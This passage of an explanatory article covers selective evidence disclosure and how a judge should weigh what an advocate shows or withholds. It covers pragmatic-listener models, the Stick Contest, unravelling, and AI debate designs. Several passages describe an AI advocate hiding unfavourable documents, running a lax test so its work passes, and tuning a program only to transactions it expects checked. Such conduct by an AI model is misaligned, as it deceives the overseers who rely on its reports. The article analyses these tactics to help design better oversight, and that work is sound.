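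score of u = ln(literal belief in w after u) + β × ln(literal belief in w\* after u)

The first term rewards informing the listener and the second rewards persuading it. A false item would leave the literal listener with no belief in the true state, and the natural logarithm (ln) of zero is minus infinity, so the speaker never lies. The bias parameter, β, sets how much the speaker cares about persuasion. The parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the item with the highest score. The chance of choosing an item is proportional to *e* raised to the power of α times its score. In the experiment below, every item is true and equally informative, so the first term doesn't affect the choice. Only the product of α and β then matters, and Barnett and colleagues set α to 1. This gives the simpler rule described earlier, in which the chance of showing an item is proportional to its persuasiveness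 raised to the power β.

The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

belief in w after u ∝ P(the speaker shows u, if w is the true state) × prior belief in w

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". This listener is a selection-aware judge. Evidence can backfire with this judge because the speaker's chances of showing each item must add up to 1, so the speaker is less likely to show a weak item in a state that also contains a stronger one. When the speaker does show a weak item, the judge therefore assigns less probability to the states that contain stronger items.

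When β is 0, the speaker chooses at random, so the pragmatic listener has nothing to correct for and agrees with the literal one. When β is very large, the speaker always shows its strongest item, so the listener can conclude that nothing stronger exists. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) describes a version of this without probabilities. A listener who knows what the speaker would say in each state can rule out every state in which the speaker would have said something else. The paper also considers speakers who, over repeated encounters, mislead the listener about how they choose what to say.

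### The Stick Contest

Barnett and colleagues tested the model with the stick game described earlier, which they call the Stick Contest. Two contestants with opposite incentives see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. Each contestant shows one stick to a judge, who decides whether the average length of the five is above five inches. The game avoids a problem with invented court cases, where people may disagree about how strong a witness is or how strong a case they should have expected.

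The table below gives the correct probability that the sticks average more than five inches, given the one stick shown by the contestant who wants a "longer" verdict. It covers both extremes of β, assumes that stick lengths are whole inches drawn independently, and leaves out sets that average exactly five inches.

| Stick shown | Contestant picks at random (β = 0) | Contestant always shows its longest (β very large) |
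|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 58% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 66% | 21% |
| 8 inches | 73% | 51% |
| 9 inches | 79% | 74% |

A six-inch stick is mildly good evidence that the five sticks average more than five inches if it was picked at random. If it is the longest of the five, the other four can be no longer than six inches, yet they must average more than 4.75 inches for the overall average to exceed five. In simulations by Barnett and colleagues, the effect appears first for the shortest supporting sticks and spreads to longer ones as β rises.

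In the expectation phase, the 723 participants looked at an example set of sticks (2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches) and chose the one they thought each contestant would show first. The 67% who expected the strongest stick formed one group and the rest formed the other. In the judging phase, each participant saw one stick from one contestant and moved a slider to show which way they were leaning. The stick's strength varied between participants, and the weakest stick was one inch from the midpoint. Participants later saw a stick from the other contestant, but the main analysis uses only the first judgement.

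On a scale where 50 is neutral and 100 is certainty in the contestant's favour, people who expected the strongest stick moved to an average of 34.7 (95% confidence interval 32.3 to 37.3) when they saw the weakest one. People who had not expected the strongest stick stayed at 50.1. One participant in the first group said "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there". A participant in the second group said the contestant seemed to be playing as they themselves had, and assumed more long sticks were to come.

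Neither group matched the calculated extremes. The first group's 34.7 is far above 3%, which makes sense if they thought the contestant would usually, but not always, show its best stick. The second group's 50.1 is below the 58% that a face-value judge should reach, so these participants gave the stick no credit. The fitted model handles this shortfall by lowering every predicted response by about 11 points to allow for a bias in how people use the slider, but it does not explain where the bias comes from.

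The difference between the groups is probably not a fluke, because this experiment was a preregistered repeat of an earlier one with 708 participants. In the earlier experiment, 60% of participants expected the strongest stick. That group moved to 37.5 after seeing a six-inch stick, and the others again showed no weak evidence effect.

### Does the pragmatic model fit best?

The experiment supports the link between expectations and judgements better than it supports this particular model of that link. Barnett and colleagues compared their model with older ones in which people do not reason about the speaker. The simplest of these, in which positive evidence always raises belief, fitted the data poorly.

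A closer rival came from McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, who ran four experiments in which people heard two sides of a dispute. A case that weakly supported one side when people judged it on its own often made listeners more confident in the other side. McKenzie and colleagues proposed that listeners compare a case with a *minimum acceptable strength*, which is higher than neutral because they know that each side has picked its own evidence:

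change in belief = weight × (strength of the case − minimum acceptable strength)

A case that supports a claim still lowers belief in it if the case is weaker than the minimum listeners demand. Listeners also demand a stronger case from the second side when the first side's case was strong.

Barnett and colleagues scored the models with a measure that penalises complexity, where lower scores are better. The pragmatic model scored −16.4, the minimum-strength model −13.3 and the simplest model 57.7. The first two scores each have a standard error of more than 9, so the gap of 3.1 between them is weak evidence that the pragmatic model is better. The paper doesn't give a standard error for the difference, which would be more useful. The pragmatic model also led only when it used each person's answers from the expectation phase. Without them, it scored −13.3 too. The comparison did not include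 a minimum-strength model with a separate minimum for each group, which might have done equally well.

The two accounts are easy to combine. The minimum-strength model describes the minimum people set, and the Bayesian calculation gives a reason for it. For an advocate that shows everything it can, the break-even share of 29% puts the minimum at 1.47 documents in a pool of five and 2.9 in a pool of ten. Barnett and colleagues likewise suggest that researchers could derive the minimum from expectations about the speaker.

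The experiment is also limited in what it can show about cause, because Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations but did not change them. The people who expected the strongest stick might differ in some other way, such as how much attention they paid, that explains both what they expected and how they judged. The two groups did about equally well on checks of attention and consistency, with pass rates of 89% and 86% on the strictest one, and excluding those who failed barely changed the result. But an experiment would be more convincing if it trained some people on contestants who show their best stick and others on contestants who hold back. Everybody also answered the question about contestants before acting as judge, which may have prompted them to think about the contestants' choices in a way that someone reading an AI's report might not.

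Later work gives the general approach some support. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a Bayesian extension of the same family of models best described how people decide how much to trust an adviser. It also cites a 2026 finding that listeners do not guard against speakers who anticipate and exploit this kind of reasoning.

### Faint praise

In the Stick Contest, everybody knew that the contestants could see all five sticks. The effect should shrink if the speaker knows less. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested this by giving 95 students a fictional application from James, who wanted to study mathematics at university. Some read in a reference letter that James was punctual and always did his best to look smart. The letter was from either a mathematics teacher who had taught him throughout his A-level course or a personal tutor who met him once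 a term.

The remark about punctuality significantly lowered ratings of James when it came from the teacher, but had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor. When the teacher first praised James's mathematical ability at length, adding the remark raised his rating. This increase is hard to explain if people average the evidence they hear, because a weak remark should then lower a high rating more than it lowers a middling rating.

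Harris and colleagues explain the fall by what the letter leaves out. A teacher can say that James is good at mathematics, say that he is not, or say nothing about it. Silence counts against James whenever

P(silence, if he is good) < P(silence, if he is not)

Suppose that a teacher would mention mathematical talent in 80% of letters for good students and 10% of letters for weak ones, and would never openly call a student weak. A letter that doesn't mention talent then has a likelihood ratio of 20 to 90, which lowers the reader's belief that the student is good from 50% to 18%. If a tutor who hardly knows the student would mention talent in 10% and 5% of letters, the ratio is 90 to 95, and belief falls only to 49%. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, call this kind of inference from silence an implicit argument from ignorance. They compare the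 teacher's letter to a railway timetable. A traveller who does not find Oxford on the timetable can conclude that the train does not stop there, because the timetable is supposed to list every stop.

The students also estimated the probabilities in the inequality, so Harris and colleagues could compare each person's rating with the one Bayes' rule implied. The correlation was 0.43, with no adjustable parameters in the model, which is respectable for individual judgements but leaves most of the variation unexplained. A further test was less informative. Of the 62 students who read only the weak remark and gave estimates, all but four gave ones that satisfied the inequality. Those four showed no faint praise effect, but four people are too few to establish much. Nearly all the students who read the tutor's letter also satisfied the inequality, so the model predicted at least a slight fall for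 them too.

### Falls in belief without an advocate

Weak evidence for a claim can also lower people's belief in it when nobody is obviously arguing for a side, and then the drop may be a mistake. The Brown University psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported this in 2011. In one example (Brown University, 2011), people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Some first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for buying one. They gave lower estimates than people who hadn't read about the credit, even though others who saw only the sentence about it rated it as evidence for higher adoption.

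The researchers found the same pattern when people bet on the 2010 congressional elections. In one question, about whether Republicans would win the House of Representatives, the weak evidence was that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race there (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013).

Fernbach and colleagues think that people focus on the cause they are shown and forget the others. Someone reading about the tax credit asks whether $250 would persuade many people to buy an electric car, and stops thinking about cheaper batteries or more expensive petrol. The researchers also considered whether people take weak evidence to mean that no stronger evidence exists, and reported that their second experiment ruled this out. A commenter under *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about the paper, objected that readers ought to consider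 why somebody reported the evidence to them. That is a fair point about evidence in general, but it does not answer the second experiment. Barnett and colleagues accept that both processes may occur, so they tested whether the effect varies with what people expect of the speaker. Forgetting other causes would not predict that variation.

Only one of these falls in belief is justified. A judge who becomes less confident in an AI's claim after seeing one weak document can ask what it would have believed if the same document had been drawn at random. In the five-document example, a supporting document drawn at random should bring the judge's belief to 67%. If the judge's belief would have fallen even then, the judge has probably stopped considering other reasons why the claim might be true.

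## Interpreting what the advocate left out

When the advocate showed one document out of five, the judge could also infer something about the other four, because the judge knew that the advocate had read them all. Often the judge doesn't know what the advocate has examined. If an AI reports on a program's speed but not its security, the judge has to decide whether the AI found a security problem or never looked for one.

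Economists have a standard argument, called *unravelling*, that an advocate known to hold information will disclose it, because the judge will treat silence as a sign that the information is unfavourable.

### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose an inspector has given a product a grade from 1 to 5, and every grade is equally likely. The seller can show the buyer the inspector's certificate or say nothing. The seller wants the buyer to guess as high a grade as possible, and the buyer wants to guess correctly.

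Suppose buyers at first read nothing into silence and guess that a silent seller has a 3, the average grade. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing their certificates, so only those with a 1, 2 or 3 stay silent. Once buyers notice this, they lower their guess to 2, and sellers with a 3 now gain by showing theirs. Buyers then lower their guess to 1.5, the average of the remaining grades, so sellers with a 2 show theirs as well. Only sellers with a 1 are still silent, so buyers know every seller's grade even though no rule requires disclosure.

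The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It suggests that a government need not make sellers reveal the quality of their products if the sellers can prove it cheaply. But in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) note that disclosure is far from complete in practice. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, and universities often publicise only the rankings in which they do well.

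### When the argument breaks down

Unravelling works if the seller can show the certificate for free and the buyer can verify it. The buyer must also know that the seller has a grade, and whether the seller wants the buyer to guess high or low. If any of these conditions fails, a seller who stays silent may have a grade better than 1.

Suppose showing the certificate costs the seller the equivalent of three-quarters of a grade. A seller with a 2 would gain only half a grade by showing it, because buyers already guess 1.5 when a seller is silent. So sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and the guess stays at 1.5. An AI advocate may have a similar reason to leave out a long proof that would use up most of its word limit, or a document that contains a customer's personal data.

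If anyone could print a certificate, every seller would print a 5, and buyers would learn nothing from a certificate or its absence. Genuine certificates can also be vague. If they show only "pass" for grades of 3 and above, buyers will guess a grade of 4 when they see one and 1.5 when they don't.

The process can stop at its first step if the buyer is unsure what the seller wants. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to be an owner who wants a high valuation or a tenant who wants a low one. The owner hides low grades and the tenant hides high ones, so the buyer's estimate stays at 3 when the speaker is silent.

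### An advocate that may have nothing to show

In practice, the judge will often be unsure whether the advocate has the information at all. In the five-document example, showing nothing moved the judge's belief from 50% to 19%, because the judge was certain that the advocate had read everything. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the advocate never searched. If it never searched, it will show nothing whether the claim is true or false, so the chances of silence are

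if the claim is true: 30% + (70% × 7.78%) = 35.4%

if the claim is false: 30% + (70% × 32.77%) = 52.9%

The likelihood ratio is 0.67, and belief falls only to 40%.

This also gives the advocate a reason to hide some of its good evidence. If the advocate found one supporting document and shows it, the judge knows that the advocate searched and answers 39%. If the advocate shows nothing, the judge stays at 40%, so hiding the document works slightly better. A judge who expects this should still answer about 40% after silence. The advocate would do better to show the document if the chance that it never searched were below about 26%.

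Ronald Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) analysed this kind of uncertainty. As *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* summarises their models, advocates show their evidence only if it is good enough. Those with weaker evidence stay silent and can't be distinguished from advocates who have none.

The judge may also know that the advocate has evidence but not how much. Unravelling then fails because the advocate cannot prove it has nothing more, as Jiang explains in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*. Jiang's main example is a new hedge fund, which trades with its own money for a while before it accepts outside investors. The investors don't know when trading began. The manager cannot publish only the good weeks but can choose when the published record starts.

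Suppose the fund had two good weeks, then two bad ones, then two good ones. The manager could publish the last two weeks or all six. Either way the good weeks outnumber the bad by two, and in Jiang's model an investor who takes the record at face value considers only this difference. Jiang finds that the manager will publish all six weeks, because a fund that had traded for only two could not publish six. Including the two bad weeks therefore does not hurt the manager, and investors should not take it as a sign of candour.

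An advocate can also avoid having bad news by not looking for it. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who secretly chooses what to learn. If the sender can prove sufficiently good news, the judge ends up knowing everything the sender learned, as unravelling predicts, but the sender may have chosen to learn very little.

For example, suppose 30% of programs like the one under review are sound, and a company accepts any program that is at least 50% likely to be sound. A thorough test would pass only the sound programs, which are 30% of the total. A lax test passes every sound program and three in seven of the faulty ones. In total, 60% of programs pass the lax test, and half of those are sound, which is just enough for the company to accept them. An AI that wants its work accepted can therefore double its chance of acceptance by running the lax test instead of the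 thorough one, even if it reports the result honestly.

### Imitating a better sample

When the data set is large, the advocate can choose which results to leave out so that the rest look exactly like what one would expect if its claim were true. The economist Ying Gao analyses this in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*.

In one of Gao's examples, a developer shows a buyer some of the past predictions of an algorithm that predicts rain. The developer can leave out predictions but cannot invent them. The table shows the results that a good and a poor algorithm would produce, and how the developer of a poor one could use 1,500 predictions.

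| Outcome | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm | Poor algorithm, 1,500 predictions | Shown to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% | 600 | 600 |
| Predicted rain, rained | 20% | 20% | 300 | 200 |
| Predicted rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% | 450 | 100 |
| Predicted dry, rained | 10% | 10% | 150 | 100 |

The developer drops 500 predictions, and the other 1,000 match a good algorithm's record exactly, so the buyer can't tell from the proportions that anything is missing. The poor algorithm's only disadvantage is that its developer needs 1.5 times as much data. That factor is the largest likelihood ratio in the table, 60% divided by 40%, because the developer runs out of correct predictions of dry weather first.

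The buyer therefore has to compare the size of the sample with how much data the developer might have. Suppose the buyer starts out 50% confident that the algorithm is good and knows that no developer has more than 1,500 predictions. The buyer thinks 750 is the most likely number, with numbers further from it steadily less likely. By Gao's formulas, a perfect-looking sample of more than 1,000 predictions proves that the algorithm is good, since a developer with a poor one would have needed more than 1,500 to produce it. A sample of 750 raises the buyer's confidence only to 57%, and a sample below 500 lowers it to 31%. A judge who took the sample at face value would be almost certain in every case that the algorithm is good.

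This suspicion hurts an honest developer who has a good algorithm but only 400 predictions. The developer's best option is to show all 400.

Imitation is harder when the buyer asks for evidence that a false claim rarely produces. Suppose the buyer asks for correct dry predictions in two groups, ordinary days and days when other forecasters expected rain. The second group might make up 10% of a good algorithm's results and 2% of a poor one's. The developer of the poor algorithm would need five times as much data as the developer of the good one to show the same sample, so a developer with at most 1,500 predictions could imitate a sample of no more than 300. Imitation also gets harder as the buyer learns how much data exists. If the buyer knows that the algorithm made a prediction every day for four years, a developer who shows 1,000 has to explain why the other 461 are missing.

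Gao assumes data sets so large that chance has no effect. A buyer with a few dozen predictions would have to allow for chance as well as selection.

### What people infer from silence

The theory assumes that the judge interprets silence correctly. Jin and colleagues tested whether people do, using a game much like the graded product example. In their main sessions, 324 people played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders could not lie. They earned more when the guess was higher, while receivers earned more when it was closer to the secret number.

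Among players who kept one role throughout and received no feedback, senders reported 97% of the 5s, 95% of the 4s and 82% of the 3s. They reported only 42% of the 2s, although unravelling predicts that they would report them all. When the sender said nothing, receivers guessed too high.

| | One role, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
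| Average guess | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average hidden number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

A guess of 1, the guess that follows from the unravelling argument, would have been too low on average because senders were hiding many 2s and some higher numbers. A good judge therefore had to respond to what senders actually did.

Receivers mainly misjudged which numbers senders reported. They knew that senders hardly ever reported a 1, but receivers in fixed roles thought that senders reported 27% of the 2s, when senders actually reported 42%. They therefore overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2. Neither taking turns as the sender nor raising the stakes tenfold corrected this. Jin and colleagues also showed some players how often senders in their session had reported each number, but this did not significantly change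 the players' guesses. Only players who learned the true number after every round improved. The published version of the paper, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), accordingly limits its conclusion to people who do not get repeated feedback.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared hiding evidence with selecting it. They told 414 students that an urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. The urn held balls marked A, B, C or D, with 45% As and 10% Ds if it was red, and 10% As and 45% Ds if it was yellow. The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver some of those balls, up to a limit of either one or three. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher the estimate. Depending on the group, the sender saw ten balls, fifty, or only as many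 as could be shown, and everyone knew the number.

When senders had only as many balls as they were allowed to show, they hid about a third of them. When they had ten or fifty to choose from, they showed nearly as many as the rules allowed and picked good ones. A judge who checks only whether senders showed fewer balls than allowed would therefore miss most of the distortion in those two groups.

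Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. When the sender had drawn a single ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which is correct. When the sender had picked the A from fifty balls, they put it at 64%. Even a yellow urn produces at least one A in fifty draws 99.5% of the time, so if every sender showed the best ball, the right answer would be almost exactly 50%.

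Not every sender did, so Farina and colleagues also calculated the best response to what the senders actually showed. For messages of equal quality, receivers who saw one ball should have lowered their answers by about 26 points when the sender had fifty balls instead of one, but they lowered them by 17. Receivers who saw three balls should have lowered their answers by 43 points, but they lowered them by 28. In both cases they made about two-thirds of the correction.

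Some senders were reluctant to mislead. They showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed their worst when it was yellow. These senders made up 9% of the group that could show three balls out of ten, and 17% of the group that could show three out of fifty. Their choices cost them money and made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts. An AI trained only to win verdicts may have no such reluctance, so a judge who has learned how much to trust evidence selected by people could trust evidence selected by the AI too much.

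### What the judge can ask for

The simplest way for a judge to make silence easier to interpret is to require the advocate to state what it searched, backed by a computer log that it cannot edit. In the five-document example, an advocate that knows the judge will see the log can't pretend that it never looked. It does better to show its one supporting document, so silence once again lowers the judge's belief to 19%.

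The judge should also specify the search, because a log does not stop the advocate from choosing one that is unlikely to find anything bad. For the program under review, the judge should name the thorough test in advance. Escudé finds that a judge does best when the sender can prove only conclusive results, because a sender who gets no credit for a partly convincing result has a reason to find out the truth. This works only if a conclusive test exists and the sender has the resources to run it.

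The judge can also decide which items the advocate must show, and can then take that evidence at face value. A rule about how many items to show does little good if the advocate has plenty to choose from. Farina and colleagues observe that requiring senders to use their full allowance would barely affect those with ten or fifty balls, who nearly always used it anyway.

Whether this is worth doing depends on the size of the evidence pool. Suppose the customer's advocate can show up to three supporting documents, and the judge allows correctly for how it chose them. Alternatively, the judge picks three documents at random and reads them whatever they contain. If half of all claims are true, the judge decides correctly this often:

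| Documents in the pool | Advocate picks three | Judge picks three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 67% |
| 10 | 76% | 67% |
| 20 | 60% | 67% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% |

With a pool of five or ten documents, the advocate's selection is more useful than a random one. The advocate has read every document, so if it can't find three good ones, the judge learns something about the whole pool. With fifty, it can almost always find three, and the judge would do about as well by guessing. Farina and colleagues predicted a similar rise and fall for senders who could show three balls. The predicted correlation between the truth and the receiver's answer rises from 0.70 when the sender has three balls to choose from to 0.85 with ten, then drops to 0.24 with fifty.

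The figures for the advocate's selection also depend on the judge knowing the size of the pool. A judge who has no idea of the size should usually pick the items rather than let the advocate do it. If an AI knows in advance which transactions the judge will check, it can make the program work on those and neglect the rest, so the judge should choose them after the AI has finished the program but before the AI reports on it.

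When the judge cannot inspect items, it can at least list the subjects that the advocate must address. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. The senders expected receivers to be suspicious if they revealed only one attribute. Receivers did not become more suspicious, so the effect might fade if senders learned this.

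The judge can also ask for a particular document. An advocate that can show only three documents out of fifty has to leave out most of them whatever they contain, so the absence of any one means little. If the judge asks for a document and allows it in addition to the three, lack of space can no longer explain its absence.

Suppose the judge thinks the customer's claim is 50% likely to be true and asks the advocate for the report that the supplier's engineers wrote the week before shipping. The judge thinks the report would support the claim 70% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and expects the advocate to produce the report only if it supports the claim. If the log shows that the advocate has the report, the chance that the advocate doesn't produce it is 30% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so not receiving it lowers the judge's belief in the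 claim to 27%. If there is a 20% chance that the advocate never had the report, those figures become 44% and 84%, and the judge's belief falls to 34%.

The advocate may give an innocent reason for refusing to share the report, such as a duty of confidentiality. If the reason would apply equally to true and false claims, and the judge is sure that it is genuine, the refusal is not evidence either way. If the judge is unsure, it can ask a third party who is allowed to read the report whether the report supports the claim.

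Requests for missing evidence can also do harm. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which one party may test its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld something relevant. They find that this makes judgments worse unless the court has suitable safeguards. A judge could make a similar mistake by treating every unanswered request as an admission, even when the requested document never existed. The judge should estimate how often an advocate with a true claim would have to refuse the same request, and check that estimate against resolved cases. Given how Jin and colleagues' players learned, it would help the judge to find out, soon after the verdict, what each refused document contained.

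## Adding an opposing advocate

So far the judge has had to infer what an advocate left out. An opposing advocate who has read the same documents can show the judge the missing evidence. The judge then has less to infer, so an opponent helps most when the judge ignores how the evidence was selected.

### Two advocates and five documents

In the earlier example, a customer claimed that a supplier knew a part was faulty, and an AI advocate showed the judge at most three supporting documents from a pool of five. Suppose a second AI argues for the supplier, having read the same five documents, and shows the judge at most three that oppose the claim. Half of all such claims are true, and if the judge ends up thinking the claim is exactly 50% likely to be true, the judge flips a coin. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

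| Pool and limit | Judge | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 documents, up to 3 each | Face-value | 56% | 72% |
| | Selection-aware | 70% | 72% |
| 50 documents, up to 3 each | Face-value | 50% | 50% |
| | Selection-aware | 50% | 50% |
| 50 documents, up to 15 each | Face-value | 50% | 95% |
| | Selection-aware | 94% | 95% |

With one advocate and five documents, the face-value judge accepts the claim whenever it sees a document. If it sees none, it stays at 50% and tosses the coin. It therefore gets 96% of true claims right but only 16% of false ones, an average of 56%. (The earlier figure of 62% was for a judge that always rejected at 50%.)

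With two advocates, the judge only has to count which side presents more documents. If the claim is true, supporting documents outnumber opposing ones 62.5% of the time, and the numbers are equal 18.9% of the time. By guessing at random on ties, the judge is right 72% of the time. Accuracy is the same for false claims, because the probabilities for supporting and opposing documents swap. A judge who read all five documents would do no better. The limit of three documents per advocate never changes the verdict, because only one side can have three or more of the five documents, so a side that reaches the limit is always ahead.

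The opponent also corrects the face-value judge's confidence. The face-value and selection-aware judges could differ by 31 points with one advocate, but never differ by more than about two points with two. When the customer's advocate shows a single document, the selection-aware judge's belief was 39% without an opponent. Now it should be 67% if the supplier's advocate has nothing to show, and 33% if that advocate shows two opposing documents.

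When each side can show at most three of 50 documents, both can almost always find three that support their case, so the judge learns almost nothing from either. A judge who could read all 50 would be right about 97% of the time, and raising the limit to 15 recovers most of that accuracy. At that limit, an opponent replaces the judge's own correction for selection. Adding one raises the selection-aware judge's accuracy by only about one percentage point, but takes the face-value judge from guessing to 95%.

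An opponent can keep the judge from being overconfident even where it cannot improve the verdict. Suppose the pool holds 50 documents, the limit is three, and the judge wrongly believes that the pool holds five. With one advocate, the judge sees three supporting documents and is 85% confident, when it should be barely above 50%. With two, it sees three on each side and stays at 50%, correctly treating the verdict as a coin toss. Six documents cannot come from a pool of five, so the judge also discovers its mistake, but the 50% answer does not depend on that discovery. Three documents on each side are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, whatever the size of the pool. A judge that wrongly assumed ten documents would notice nothing odd, and would answer 72% with one advocate and 50% with two.

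### When competition replaces scepticism

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) gives the general result that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. In other settings, the judge needs both competition and scepticism.

The graded product from the previous section shows why. An owner wants a high valuation and a tenant wants a low one, and each can show the inspector's certificate. Suppose a naive buyer guesses 3 when nobody shows it. If the grade is 4 or 5, the owner gains by showing the certificate, and if it is 1 or 2, the tenant does. If the grade is 3, the buyer is already right. The same argument works for any other guess, so the buyer doesn't have to interpret silence.

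The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as requiring that, in every possible state of the world, at least one party wants the judge to know that state. That party must also have the evidence and be able to prove which state holds. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) gives the benchmark that relying on interested parties is safe when they are well informed and would lose too much by misreporting to do it. In the example with 50 documents and a limit of three, the condition fails because neither party can show enough to establish the truth.

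An opponent who knows less is a weaker safeguard. Suppose that, in the original pool of five documents, the supplier's advocate has a 50% chance of missing each opposing document. The face-value judge then accepts half of all false claims, up from 28% with a thorough opponent, and is right 67% of the time overall. A selection-aware judge who knows that the advocate misses documents is right 70% of the time, hardly more often than with no opponent. The face-value judge mistakenly treats the weaker advocate's short list as if it came from an equally good search.

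Whether an opposing advocate helps also depends on what it costs to produce evidence. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a trial in which both litigants pay to produce evidence. The jury is biased and treats the evidence as a random sample, yet it reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce some. If one litigant cannot afford to produce any, this result no longer holds.

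Economists have found that competition between advocates can either increase or reduce disclosure, and *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites models of both kinds. One reason is that advocates may hold different evidence, as in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026). In a model of this kind by Kartik and colleagues, when one advocate discloses more, the other discloses less if disclosure is costly and more if concealment is costly. Advocates may also lie if lying is costly rather than impossible. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) finds that a second source with the opposite bias can restrain the first but may itself be drawn into costly misreporting.

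### Equal time can still mislead

Giving each side equal space can make rare evidence look as common as ordinary evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) analyses a judge who takes evidence at face value and averages whatever two opposed advocates show.

In one example, a fifth of observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. Suppose each advocate has 100 studies, 20 that found a 9 and 80 that found a 4. The advocate who wants a high answer shows only 9s, and the other shows only 4s. If each fills half the judge's reading time, the judge averages 9 and 4 and gets 6.5.

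Cao and Sun's remedy is to assign every study a fixed amount of space in advance, which an advocate must leave blank if it withholds the study. The first advocate then shows its 20 nines and leaves 80 spaces blank, while the second shows its 80 fours and leaves 20 blank. The judge sees 20 nines and 80 fours, which average 5. A judge who takes these at face value gets the right answer, even though each advocate withheld every study that hurt its side.

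To apply the same rule to the payments program, a judge could list tests, assign half to each debater, and accept from each only the results of its own tests. A debater could leave a result blank but couldn't use the space to repeat a better one. The rule is less reliable when the debaters draw on different kinds of evidence. The right division of space may then depend on the answer the judge is trying to find, so no single division works in every case. Letting debaters move even a little space from withheld items to favourable ones can make the judge less accurate.

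Advocates may also agree on the documents and argue about what they mean. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial decision-making*, model two litigants who each propose an explanation of the same evidence and the damages that follow from it. If the court can always tell which explanation fits better, both litigants propose the best one, because any exaggeration would lose to a slightly smaller one. If the court sometimes errs, exaggeration pays. The chance that the plaintiff wins is

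L_P^λ ÷ (L_P^λ + L_D^λ)

where L_P and L_D measure how well the plaintiff's and the defendant's explanations fit the evidence, and λ measures how well the court tells them apart. If the plaintiff's explanation fits four times as well, it wins 94% of the time when λ is 2, 80% when λ is 1, and 50% when λ is 0. Froeb and colleagues find that an error-prone court's decisions can be biased, and that the bias favours the party with the less likely, more extreme explanation. The bias shrinks as the evidence grows or the court improves. For a judge of AI debates, this is a reason not to split the difference between two interpretations just because each has an advocate.

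### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey give a mathematical account of a debate between AI systems, which they call *feature debate*. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some quantity, also between 0 and 1, that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature each until both have had N turns. The judge is the face-value judge described earlier, and it knows in advance how likely each possible world is. Each debater's score depends on where the judge's belief ends up:

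score of debater 1 = |final belief − answer 2| − |final belief − answer 1|

If debater 1 answers 0.9, debater 2 answers 0.3, and the judge ends at 0.7, then debater 1 scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and debater 2 scores −0.2.

After both debaters answer, the one with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's belief and the other tries to lower it. Whoever speaks last has an advantage because the other can't reply. With perfect play, the judge's belief therefore ends at a low value if the debater trying to lower it speaks last, and at a high value if the other does. When the order is random, Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those from the low value to the high one. A debater who answers outside that range loses, on average, half the answer's distance from it. Debaters therefore do best by predicting the judge's final belief, which matches the truth only if the debate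 leads the judge to it.

If each debater has N turns, the judge can reach the right answer to any question that depends on no more than N features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. But for some questions that depend on N + 1 features, the average error is half the range of possible answers, and in the worst case the judge is completely wrong. The error is smaller if each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it. It is then at most the range divided by 2^⌊√N⌋, even if a turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature. That is an eighth of the range after nine turns each and a thirty-second after 25.

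### The error from unshown evidence

Kovařík and Carey can calculate the error exactly when the items are independent pieces of evidence, like the supplier's documents. The judge adds up the log-odds of the items it sees and misses whatever is left:

correct log-odds − judge's log-odds = strength of unshown support − strength of unshown opposition

Suppose 20 of the 50 documents support the claim and 10 oppose it, and each of these doubles or halves the odds. After the judge sees three from each side, 17 supporting and seven opposing documents remain. The judge is at 50%, but the right answer is ten doublings higher, at odds of 1,024 to 1. The judge's error depends on the difference between the number of unseen documents on each side. If 17 remained on both sides, the judge would have missed more evidence and still been right.

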